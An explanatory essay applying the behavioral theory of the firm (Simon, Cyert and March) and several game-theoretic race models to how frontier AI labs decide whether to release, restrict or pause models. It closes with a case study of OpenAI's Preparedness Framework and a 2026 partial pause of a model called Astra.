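# The behavioral theory of the firm and frontier AI developers' decisions to release or pause

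## The theory and the decisions it is applied to

The behavioral theory of the firm explains how companies make decisions. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, set it out in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They studied what happens inside a company: the targets managers work to, the procedures staff follow, the conflicts between departments, and where people look for solutions when something goes wrong. Standard economics had treated a company as one person with full information who always picks the most profitable course.

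Frontier AI developers, usually called "labs", are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Several labs have published rules in which they name dangerous abilities in advance and promise to strengthen safeguards or stop once a model has them. The question is whether a lab stops when its own model has one of these abilities.

Whether a lab releases or pauses a model depends partly on how dangerous the model is, and much of the rest depends on how companies decide. If a lab acts like one careful person who weighs every option, it stops when the expected harm of going on exceeds the expected gain, so an outsider who wants to predict a stop should estimate harms and gains. If it acts as Cyert and March described, harms and gains still matter, but the outsider would first want to know which team ran the tests, what result counts as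 a pass, what the lab did last time, and when the launch is due. Two observers who agree on how dangerous a model is can therefore predict different decisions by the lab.

### From bounded rationality to the 1963 book

The theory grew out of the work of Herbert Simon, who taught alongside Cyert and March. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a field study he made in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the public playgrounds together. The agencies' heads seemed to agree on the aims of the program, and neither seemed to want the other's territory, yet they argued continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar spent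 on each brought the same benefit.

The officials could not do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar of maintenance or a dollar of supervision bought. The two also had incompatible ideas of what a playground was. The public works administrator saw it as a patch of green in a crowded gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played together with adult help. Simon called this pattern subgoal identification. When people cannot connect an organization's overall goal to concrete actions, they judge decisions by a smaller goal that they can connect to those actions. Which goal they choose depends on their job and experience.

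Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, later found the same thing among business executives who had read a written case about a company in difficulty. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem. Manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. (This is evidence about what executives notice on paper, which is some way short of evidence about what their companies then do.)

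In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon generalized from such observations. He argued that people who make decisions in organizations know only fragments of what will follow from each choice, misjudge how they will feel about the results, and think of only a few of their options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out what the textbook account of choice requires. To pick the option with the highest expected value, a person needs the options, the outcomes each might lead to, and a probability and a value for every outcome, with all the values on one consistent scale. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people carry out such calculations in choices of any complexity.

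Simon illustrated the gap with chess. He roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. No player examines them all. A player can instead look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the move if one of them spoils the plan. When Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

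The name for this condition, bounded rationality, appeared in print in 1957. It means that people try to choose sensibly within the limits of what they know and can work out. Those limits come from the size of the problem as much as from the person. People cope by breaking large goals into measurable ones, by dividing the work among specialists, and by satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets every minimum requirement. In 1955, Simon offered his simplifications only as plausible ones, drawn from casual observation. Firmer evidence came from studies inside companies over the following years.

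Cyert and March did much of that work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. According to Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, they began by trying to build better models of pricing in industries with few sellers. They ended up rejecting two standard assumptions as descriptions of real firms. The first was that firms maximize profit. Cyert and March saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things, so its goals come out of bargaining and may be inconsistent. Profit is one goal, alongside sales, market share, production and inventory. The second assumption was that firms have perfect knowledge. Real firms have to search for information, which costs money, and they mostly do it when they have a reason to.

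Economists answered this kind of criticism by arguing that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. It is therefore fair to ask how well the behavioral theory predicts. The theory is also descriptive, as Augier stresses, so it does not settle whether a lab ought to stop.

### The four central ideas

Cyert and March used the term *quasi-resolution of conflict* for the way a firm operates without settling the disagreements among its departments. At a furniture maker, for example, the sales department wants every sofa in every color in the warehouse, the finance department wants little stock because stock ties up cash, and the factory wants long runs of a single model. A maximizing firm would work out the best mix. Under quasi-resolution, the managers instead give each department a target it can accept: deliver within three weeks, hold no more than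 sixty days of stock, change the production line no more than twice a week. Each department then works out how to meet its own target. When the targets conflict, the managers deal with one complaint at a time, such as late deliveries in spring and an overfull warehouse in autumn. The departments never agree about what matters most, and they seldom need to because the complaints arrive at different times. Economists have also taken this idea seriously. Gibbons, writing on March's influence, credits him with some of the answers that underlie current economic research on how organizations work inside.

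*Uncertainty avoidance* is the habit of arranging matters so that nobody has to forecast. A bakery chain that does not know what flour will cost next year will more likely sign a twelve-month contract at a fixed price than estimate the odds of various prices and plan around them. For everything else, it watches weekly sales and bakes a little more or a little less. This differs from risk aversion, because a risk-averse baker has odds in mind and pays to avoid the bad ones, while the chain has organized its business so that it needs no odds. As a result, slow, distant problems get little attention, because they do not show up in this week's figures.

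Cyert and March's concept of *problemistic search* describes when a firm starts looking for something better and where it looks. For example, an airline might aim to lose no more than five bags per thousand passengers. This target is its aspiration level, the result it treats as the border between success and failure. If losses rise to eight, managers start with the baggage hall, where the trouble showed up, and with small changes to how it already works. They add a loading crew, losses fall to 4.9, and they stop looking. A new timetable with longer connections might have cut losses to two, but they never considered it. If losses had been 4.9 all along, they would not have started looking.

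The remaining idea is *organizational learning*: firms change their goals, what they pay attention to and where they search in response to experience. Suppose a chain of toy shops runs out of its best-selling toy one December and saves the season by flying in more. The following year, its buyers count stock every week from October and call the air freight company first when a shipment is late, and head office raises the December sales target because the last season ended well. Firms keep solutions that worked as standard operating procedures and use them on the next problem that looks similar. But the chain has learned from only one Christmas. If sea freight would have arrived in time at a tenth of the cost, the new habit wastes money, and the chain has little reason to find out as long as the toys keep arriving.

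Later researchers have tested problemistic search and organizational learning many times, on decisions from research spending to acquisitions, but have done much less with uncertainty avoidance and quasi-resolution of conflict. This matters for labs because conflict between teams is probably the idea that comes to mind first. A safety team might see a test result as a sign of danger while the product team sees it as an item to clear before launch, much as the two Milwaukee officials saw different playgrounds. That is a reasonable inference from other organizations, but it is weaker evidence than direct observation of the teams at work.

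### Where a lab can stop

A lab trains a model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. The lab faces at least four decisions on the way from the plan to the public product.

- Whether to start the training run. The model does not exist yet, so the lab has only forecasts of what it will be able to do, based on earlier models.
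- Whether to continue the run. The lab can test intermediate versions, which gives it evidence about the model itself, though an unfinished model may do worse than the final one.
- Whether to use the model internally. Staff can put a finished model to work on programming or research long before any customer sees it, and some dangers, such as theft of the weights, do not wait for a release.
- Whether to release the model, and to whom.

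A pause is a temporary halt at one of these points, and its effect depends heavily on which one. A lab that delays a release while its own engineers use the model every day has paused only the release. A lab's options also depend on when it finds a sign of danger. If a test first shows a dangerous ability in the finished model, the lab has already completed the training run and can only decide about internal use and release.

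Release is a matter of degree. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) places developers on a gradient from fully closed models to models whose weights, and sometimes training data, anyone can download. At the time, the main models of Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI had downloadable weights. A lab cannot take back weights once it has published them, but it can change the terms of a model it keeps on its own servers or switch the service off.

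Labs used the middle of this range well before they had formal safety rules. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) describes how OpenAI at first withheld the weights, training code and dataset of GPT-2, one of its early language models, and then gave researchers access to its successor, GPT-3, only through its own cloud service. A company can also restrict by customer, as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did when they announced that they would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition to police forces. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, examines a similar restriction for frontier models, in which the lab first gives the new model only to defenders, such as the people who protect computer systems, while attackers are temporarily limited to the previous generation. So a lab that reaches a danger point has more choices than stopping or going ahead,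 and observers may disagree about whether a restricted release is a precaution or a launch.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A hypothetical threshold is the ability to help someone with basic training in biology produce a known pathogen. The lab tests the model for that ability and, if the model has it, must add protections before going on, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on dangerous requests. If it has no adequate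 protections, it must halt whichever activity the rule covers. A lab whose model crosses a threshold can therefore continue and still comply with its framework, provided the required safeguards are in place. The lab writes these rules, runs many of the tests and can amend the text, which is one reason to examine how the organization works as well as what the document contains.

### The evidence

Very little published work applies the behavioral theory to AI labs, despite the theory's wide influence. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting* ranks the original book among the most influential ever written on management and finds its ideas used in economics, political science and sociology as well. But formal models of AI release have tended to assume a decision-maker who finds the best option, an assumption Simon doubted. *The Oracle's Gambit* calculates the best release strategy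 for a lab and compares it with what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. *Real Option AI* (2025) explains the pattern of quiet periods, small updates and large launches as the best policy for a single firm managing its reputation.

Simon and his colleagues got much of their evidence by following particular decisions inside companies as people made them. Simon admitted that such work is slow and expensive and that companies are reluctant to allow it. Labs are unlikely to be more welcoming, since they have commercial and security secrets to protect. Without fieldwork, researchers can draw on established findings about firms in other industries and on facts about labs documented in their frameworks, the test reports they publish with new models, their announcements, and journalists' findings. A claim that a lab paused or went ahead *because of* a target or a habit is usually an inference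 from the findings about other firms to the facts about labs.

*Real Option AI* proposes to test its theory on evaluation reports, release notes and safety notices, and a behavioral account can use the same documents, but the labs write them and choose what to include. A lab's announcement may show that it paused a release but not who argued for the pause or what else they considered. The findings from other industries also have a weakness, because they come largely from decisions that firms make repeatedly. An airline handles bags every day and gets a figure on its baggage handling every month, whereas a lab releases a handful of major models a year and crosses a new capability threshold less often than that. A lab has therefore had far fewer chances to form the habits that Cyert and March described.

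## How a single optimizing developer decides whether to stop

An optimizing developer is a lab modeled as one decision-maker who compares all its options and picks the one with the highest expected value. To get an option's expected value, the lab multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Simon, Cyert and March rejected this model as a description of real companies, but it gives definite predictions about when a lab stops.

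The single-optimizer model also assumes that the lab has a complete set of options, outcomes, probabilities and values, which Simon doubted anyone works through. It assumes that the lab has one set of preferences, either because its safety researchers, sales staff and investors rank outcomes the same way or because somebody has settled their differences before the decision. The lab then chooses the option with the highest expected value, however small the margin.

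A lab can optimize without being greedy. If its owners care about harm to strangers, they can weigh that harm against the gains from continuing, and the lab will stop sooner than if they ignored it.

### A lab with three options

Suppose tests show that a lab's newly trained model has crossed a capability threshold. The lab has three options. All the figures are illustrative.

- Release the model fully now. This earns 100, with a 5% chance of a disaster.
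- Release it only to selected customers. This earns 80, with a 2% chance of a disaster.
- Pause the release for eight weeks to improve the safeguards, then release fully. Each week costs 4, so this earns 68, with a 1% chance of a disaster.

A disaster costs the lab L in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Full release is therefore worth 100 − 0.05L, restricted release 80 − 0.02L, and the delay 68 − 0.01L.

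Restricting the release gives up 20 in earnings and removes three percentage points of risk, which is worth 0.03L, so the lab gains if L is above about 667. Delaying instead of restricting gives up another 12 and removes one more percentage point of risk, so the lab gains from delaying if L is above 1,200. The lab therefore releases fully if L is below about 667, restricts the release if L is between 667 and 1,200, and delays if L is above 1,200.

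| Loss to the lab from a disaster (L) | Full release | Restricted release | Eight-week delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 72 | 64 | Full release |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 58 | Restricted release |
| 1,500 | 25 | 50 | 53 | Eight-week delay |

At L = 1,500 the lab chooses to delay by a small margin. If its engineers thought eight weeks of work would reduce the risk to 1.2% instead of 1%, the delay would be worth 50, the same as a restricted release. Probably no lab can tell a 1% chance of disaster from a 1.2% chance.

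Crossing the capability threshold changes this calculation only if the lab learns something new about the risk, for example that it is 5% rather than the 1% it had assumed. A promise to stop matters only if breaking it carries a penalty. With L at 400, a lab whose safety framework required the eight-week delay would break the rule and release fully unless the penalty, such as lost trust, exceeded 16.

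L is also the lab's own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out how much of the harm a lone developer must bear for its choice to match the best one for society. The developer receives only part of society's gain from a safe model, because users benefit too, so it should bear only part of the harm. If users gain as much as the developer does, it should bear half. A developer that bears too small a share releases some models that should be held back, and one that bears too large a share holds back some that should be released.

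### Releasing a model to find out whether it is safe

In the numerical case, the lab learns nothing more about the risk by releasing. Choi and colleagues instead consider a lone developer over two periods. It does not know whether its model is safe, but it finds out if it releases immediately. A safe model earns 1 in each period, while an unsafe one causes a disaster in the first period and the developer withdraws it. The developer could also spend the first period testing and release in the second if the test finds no problem. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones.

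To illustrate the formulas with invented figures, suppose the model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, a safe model yields a benefit of 1 in each period after release, a disaster causes a loss of 12, and the developer weights both periods equally. Releasing at once is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.6. If the test catches 80% of unsafe models, waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.02 × 12 = 0.66, so the developer waits. If the test catches only 60%, waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.04 × 12 = 0.42, so the developer releases at once.

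With these figures, the developer expects to lose 0.3 in the first period of an early release. It accepts the loss because the release will reveal what a poor test might miss, and because it can withdraw the model if things go badly. So a worse test can make an optimizing developer less cautious. Choi and colleagues note that a trial release loses its informational value if the developer cannot withdraw the technology, so the argument does not apply to published weights.

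The analysis then adds a second developer. Whoever releases first keeps the larger share of the market, because users' data improves the product and customers find it costly to switch. The two developers' models may also be similar, so that if one is safe, the other probably is too.

This example uses the same figures, but the tests are perfect and the two models are alike, so either both are safe or neither is. If a developer that releases early keeps 90% of the market after its rival also releases, the payoffs are as follows.

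| Choice in the first period | Payoff to each developer |
|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.45 each |
| One releases, the other waits | 0.51 for the early one, 0.09 for the other |
| Both release | 0.30 each |

Each developer does better by releasing early, getting 0.51 rather than 0.45 if the other waits and 0.30 rather than 0.09 if the other releases. Both therefore release and end up worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and find that it becomes more likely as the advantage of moving first grows and as the models become more alike. Similarity has this effect because similar models are more likely to both be safe, and a head start is worth most when the rival also has a safe model to sell.

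If the developer that releases early would keep only 75% of the market, neither developer gains by releasing early alone, which gives it 0.375, compared with 0.45 if both wait. But if its rival is about to release, a developer would still release too, because releasing gives it 0.30 and waiting only 0.225. Both developers waiting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes. Each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so two pairs of labs with identical estimates of the danger could make opposite choices.

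Competition can also slow developers down. Suppose the early developer would keep only 60% of the market and the tests catch 60% of unsafe models. Once one developer has released, the other's expected payoff is 0.36 if it waits to see whether a disaster follows and 0.30 if it releases too, so it waits. A lab that holds back a model may therefore be waiting for a rival's results, which an outsider could easily mistake for caution. Choi and colleagues call some outcomes of this kind "insufficient entry", but they are measuring against the developers' joint profits, so the term does not mean that more early releases would make the public safer.

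### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

In the examples so far, a developer that does not release avoids the harm from its own disaster. But a large enough catastrophe would hurt every lab, including those that had stopped. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

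When more firms share a fixed total of industry resources, they put more of that total into speed, and doom becomes more likely if one of them achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, they race even though they expect to lose from achieving it.

An optimizing firm can choose to race for a prize that isn't worth the risk. Dziuda explains the reasoning in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school. Other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for every firm. Three rivals are already racing, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A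 fourth firm that stays out expects −100. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, and it has a one-in-four chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe. It then expects about 19.5 − 110 = −90.5, which is better than staying out, so it joins. Yet even a firm that was certain to win would expect 78 − 110 = −32, so the prize does not make up for the 22% risk of catastrophe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which making the catastrophe worse deters nobody from deploying, because the catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy.

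In the numerical case, the best option depends heavily on what rivals do. Suppose they are about to release similar models, so that the total chance of a disaster is 5% if the lab releases fully, 4.5% if it restricts and 4.2% if it delays. The lab would lose L in a disaster, whoever caused it. At L = 1,500 the three options are now worth 25, 12.5 and 5, so the lab releases fully, where before it would have delayed. L would have to exceed 4,000 for delay to become the best option. The optimizer responds to its marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what is already available, including from competitors' models, so a lab can believe that the danger is very large and still find little reason to stop.

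Rivals also affect the cost of waiting, which the numerical case sets at 4 a week. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) splits the incentive to avoid delay into parts. In its example with three racing labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces cumulative hazard, the running total of catastrophe risk, by at least 0.083. Labs acting together to maximize their joint payoff would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. Of the 0.083, impatience accounts for 0.0025, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the chance to take a commercial prize from the other labs.

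Rivalry seems to explain nearly all of the labs' speed, but Gan set the strength of the contest so that his labs would race at a speed taken from a scenario. He acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of the speed is attributed to each reason. The figures illustrate how an optimizer's reasons for speed can add up, but they do not measure any real lab's reasons.

### A leader that pauses and a follower that keeps going

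A lab that pauses can start again, and its rivals can react in the meantime. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety level, representing progress in safety research or institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. The firms cannot change its pace. (A capability threshold, by contrast, stays fixed until the lab amends it.) There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

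Fudenberg and Koh examine two patterns of behavior. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call the pacing profile, the follower always races, and the leader chooses how far above the safety level to go before it pauses development. The leader may pause at once, later, or never. If it pauses, it waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other and exactly at the safety level advance together as fast as safety improves. The follower has little reason to hold back, because the risk depends on the leader's capability and catching up raises the follower's profits.

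Whether each pattern can last depends on how the risk compares with the profit from growth. Let g be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of full speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α > β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows to the speed of safety while its rival races, it loses (1 − g)α of profit growth, which is more than each firm gains when both race.

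Fudenberg and Koh's main result uses these two amounts as cutoffs for the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the actual, changing risk. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone, and firms that both start at the safety level cannot keep pacing forever. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

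In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and the safe pace is half of full speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so either pattern can hold. A firm with a small lead would then consider slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing afterwards, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of about 1.5%. It would have slowed down if it had expected the rival to settle at the safe pace after catching up.

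Whether the leader pauses also depends on how far safety is behind at the start. The leader may pause if the gap is small, but it races forever if the gap is large, because its existing model would keep creating risk during a long pause and the leader would lose a lot of growth. A safety framework, by contrast, requires a stop when safeguards have fallen behind the model's abilities.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally before the public sees them. A firm can then break an unspoken agreement to go slowly and build a lead before its rival notices. If the safe pace is half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. For risks between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the hidden period is short enough, at least when the risk can never rise above the upper cutoff. They cannot sustain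 it at low risk, however short the period is, but they can at high effective hazard, however long it is. A self-interested lab therefore has a reason to let outside evaluators see its unreleased models, provided its rivals do the same.

These models make different predictions about what a rival does when one lab slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps racing at least until it catches up. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to a safer course. In Gan's model, if the labs start out roughly level and one shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down when the commercial prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up when it is smaller. To predict a stop, an outsider therefore needs to know what each lab expects of the others, as well as assuming that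 labs optimize.

### What the models leave out by design

All of these models treat each lab as a single player, so they leave out disagreements between safety and product teams and the need to persuade a chief executive. They also fix the lab's options from the start. Developers choose between releasing early and waiting in Choi and colleagues' model, and firms choose a speed in Fudenberg and Koh's. Neither model covers how a lab discovers another option, such as a restricted release.

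The players also know a great deal. Choi and colleagues' developer knows what share of unsafe models its test will catch, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the safety level and how risk rises above it. Real labs have to estimate such things for models unlike any they have built before. In Fudenberg and Koh's main equilibria, a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the safety level, not on how its last launch went. Fudenberg and Koh also study strategies that depend on the past, but the firms use the past to decide whether to punish or reward each other, not to learn habits.

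Gan also assumes that each lab chooses one fixed share of computing power for capability research and keeps it, always spends 5% on safety, and gets no payoff from serving customers along the way, so it has no sales target to miss. He does this to isolate the incentive to develop faster, which is a good reason to simplify. Some economists would add that a firm may behave as if it had done the calculation even if it never did.

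The same simplification applies to the numerical case. With L at 1,500, the optimizing lab delays its release because it compares all three options at once. Its choice doesn't depend on which option came up first, who proposed it, or whether somebody had already promised customers a launch date.

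## Satisficing: accepting the first option that is good enough

The optimizing lab compares all its options at once. The house seller in Simon's 1955 example usually cannot, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller decides on an acceptable price, say $15,000, refuses anything lower, and takes the first offer that meets it, without learning whether a later buyer would have paid $25,000.

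Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing" the following year. It also works with several requirements at once. An option that would bring results V₁, V₂ and so on passes if each result is at least as large as its minimum (k₁, k₂ and so on). The satisficer takes the first option that passes.

Satisficing doesn't require measuring different goals on a common scale. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige. To find the better job, they would have to decide how much salary a milder winter is worth, but to find an acceptable one, they only have to check whether it meets their minimum for each. Simon pointed out that the minimums can also belong to different people. In an AI lab, for example, the sales staff and the safety staff might each have their own.

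In Simon's 1955 version of satisficing, an option passes only if every outcome it might lead to is satisfactory. A lab could never release anything under that rule, because any release carries some chance of disaster. The lab could instead set a maximum acceptable chance, but it would then have to estimate the chance for each release, which brings back some of the difficulty Simon wanted to avoid.

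When no option is good enough, Simon expected people to lower their minimums or look for more options. He expected more persistent people to rely more on searching. He had some informal evidence that people do search. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could compute. They disliked the choices and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event.

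### Carelessness, constraints and search costs

A satisficing lab can be very cautious. Unlike a careless lab, it checks its options against a standard and rejects any that fail, though it stops looking once one passes. If its standard allows at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, it may refuse releases that an optimizer would make.

Satisficing also differs from optimizing under a constraint. A lab that optimizes under a safety constraint picks the most profitable of all the options that are safe enough. Simon illustrated the difference with plans for mobilizing an economy. Planners can check whether a plan stays within the available workforce and steel-making capacity, or they can look for the best of all the plans that do. He proposed treating a good enough payoff as one more requirement. A plan is then acceptable if it stays within the limits and yields enough, and planners don't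 need to check whether another yields more.

A lab that accepts the first option that is safe enough often makes the same choice as a lab that picks the most profitable option that is safe enough. The choices match if the first lab examines its options from most to least profitable. They can differ if it examines them in another order or never thinks of the best option.

A more serious objection is that satisficing is just optimizing with search costs. The economist George Stigler based his 1961 theory of search on this principle, using the example of buying a used car. Visiting another dealer takes time but may turn up a better price, so a sensible buyer keeps looking until the likely saving no longer justifies another visit. On this view, a buyer who accepts a good-enough car has stopped searching at the optimal point.

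Simon worked through a version of the argument himself in an appendix to the 1955 paper, where he calculated the best acceptance price for the house seller. That price equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and choosing well afterwards. As an invented example, suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $200,000, $240,000 or $280,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which averages $240,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse $200,000. Refusing the first day's offer is therefore worth about $253,000 on average, so the seller should accept only $280,000 that day.

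The seller can do this calculation only if they know the odds of every offer on every remaining day. In his Nobel lecture, Simon replied to Stigler that people who find a decision too complex to optimize can hardly be expected to estimate the costs and returns of searching further. A seller who doesn't know the odds starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. But Simon accepted that people who keep adjusting their minimums to experience might, in the long run, make the same choices as if they had optimized with search costs included.

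His reply is more convincing for rare decisions than for frequent ones. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer examined 628 used-car dealers and found that 97% set prices by a form of satisficing. Most started in the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if a car had not sold after 24 days. Two similar cars in the same lot could therefore have very different prices because one had arrived earlier and already been marked down. The dealers also adapted to their market, waiting about 3% less time before cutting prices for each additional competitor in the area, which fits Stigler's view better. A lab that encounters a new kind of dangerous ability has no comparable record to learn from, so it is probably less able than a car dealer to judge what another month of study would bring.

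Real decisions can also mix optimizing and satisficing. Simon and three colleagues designed a rule for how much a factory should produce when sales fluctuate. They assumed that costs followed a simple quadratic curve, which made the best level of production easy to compute. Because the curve only approximated the factory's real costs, the optimal answer under that assumption was at best satisfactory in practice. A lab that compares three options using rough guesses about the odds is doing something similar.

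### Two requirements and three options

Suppose the lab in the numerical case now requires earnings of at least 75 and a chance of disaster of at most 3%.

| Option | Earnings | Chance of disaster | With a 3% ceiling | With a 1.5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 5% | Too dangerous | Too dangerous |
| Restricted release | 80 | 2% | Passes | Too dangerous |
| Eight-week delay | 68 | 1% | Earns too little | Earns too little |

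The lab considers full release first and rejects it. Restricted release meets both requirements, so the lab chooses it without working out the drawbacks or benefits of delaying. If the lab's loss from a disaster, L, is 1,500, the optimizer would delay.

When L doubles to 3,000, the optimizer's gain from delaying instead of restricting rises from 3 to 18. The satisficer still chooses the restricted release, because L appears in neither requirement. This insensitivity to L also distinguishes the satisficer from a lab that optimizes with search costs. If working out the delay in detail reduces that lab's payoff by 5, and the lab has a rough idea of what it might gain, it will skip the work when L is 1,500 and do it when L is 3,000.

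The satisficer is sometimes the more cautious of the two. If the loss from a disaster, L, is only 400, the optimizer releases the model fully while the satisficer still restricts it. With a 3% ceiling, the two make the same decision when L is between about 667 and 1,200. Managers can choose the ceiling with the stakes in mind, but until they revise it, a change in the stakes does not change the decision. An outsider therefore learns more about the decision from the ceiling than from L.

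With a ceiling of 1.5% on the chance of disaster, no option meets both the safety and earnings requirements. A lab that optimizes under a safety constraint would take the delay, the only option below the ceiling. The satisficing lab chooses the delay only if its earnings requirement falls to 68 or below. It might instead raise the ceiling to 2% and release to selected customers, or look for another option, such as a restricted release with closer monitoring that earns 76 and has a 1.5% chance of disaster. A stricter safety rule therefore leads the lab to choose a stop only if it also lowers its earnings target. Until the lab settles on an option, the model stays unreleased, and outsiders may see a pause even though nobody in the lab has chosen one.

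The order in which a lab considers its options matters only when more than one meets its requirements, and with these requirements at most one does. If the lab needs to earn only 65 and keeps the 3% ceiling, both the restricted release and the delay are good enough. A lab that considers the restricted release first will release the model, and a lab that considers the delay first will wait, even if the two agree on every estimate and requirement. To predict the decision, an outsider would need to know which proposal reaches the decision-makers first. Simon had no general theory of what determines that order. A house seller does not control the order in which buyers arrive, but in a lab somebody has to propose an option before it can be considered.

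### How OpenAI's rules define a pass

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains pass marks of this kind and some indication of the order. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for most of the dangers it covers. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for such a model. It may release the model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

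Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The test for release is the same whether a disaster would kill five thousand people or five million. The people applying it can require stronger safeguards against a larger disaster, but they do not have to multiply the harm by its probability, as an optimizer would.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews each proposed release and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The group can recommend the release or ask for more evidence that the safeguards work. If it finds them inadequate, it can suggest better safeguards or different release conditions. It aims to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That suggests it would consider a limited restriction before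 a long pause, which is consistent with satisficing, although a group looking for the least disruptive option that is safe enough would do the same.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra, a model it was still developing. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access.

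Other Astra work continued. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing met the new requirements by August 18, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold. The company had also paused some training because of a security incident in July. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

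This looks a lot like satisficing. OpenAI sorted its work by whether it met a requirement, and in these two announcements it gave no estimate of the chance of a disaster or of what a wider halt would achieve. But an optimizer could have made the same choice. If a training run on an isolated network is much less dangerous than the same run with internet access, stopping only the exposed runs removes much of the danger with far less disruption than stopping them all.

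It is harder to say whether the partial pause met the halt requirement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had not yet declared Astra Critical, so it could argue that the requirement did not apply. On August 18 it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks. Some development of a possibly Critical model therefore continued while OpenAI was still implementing them.

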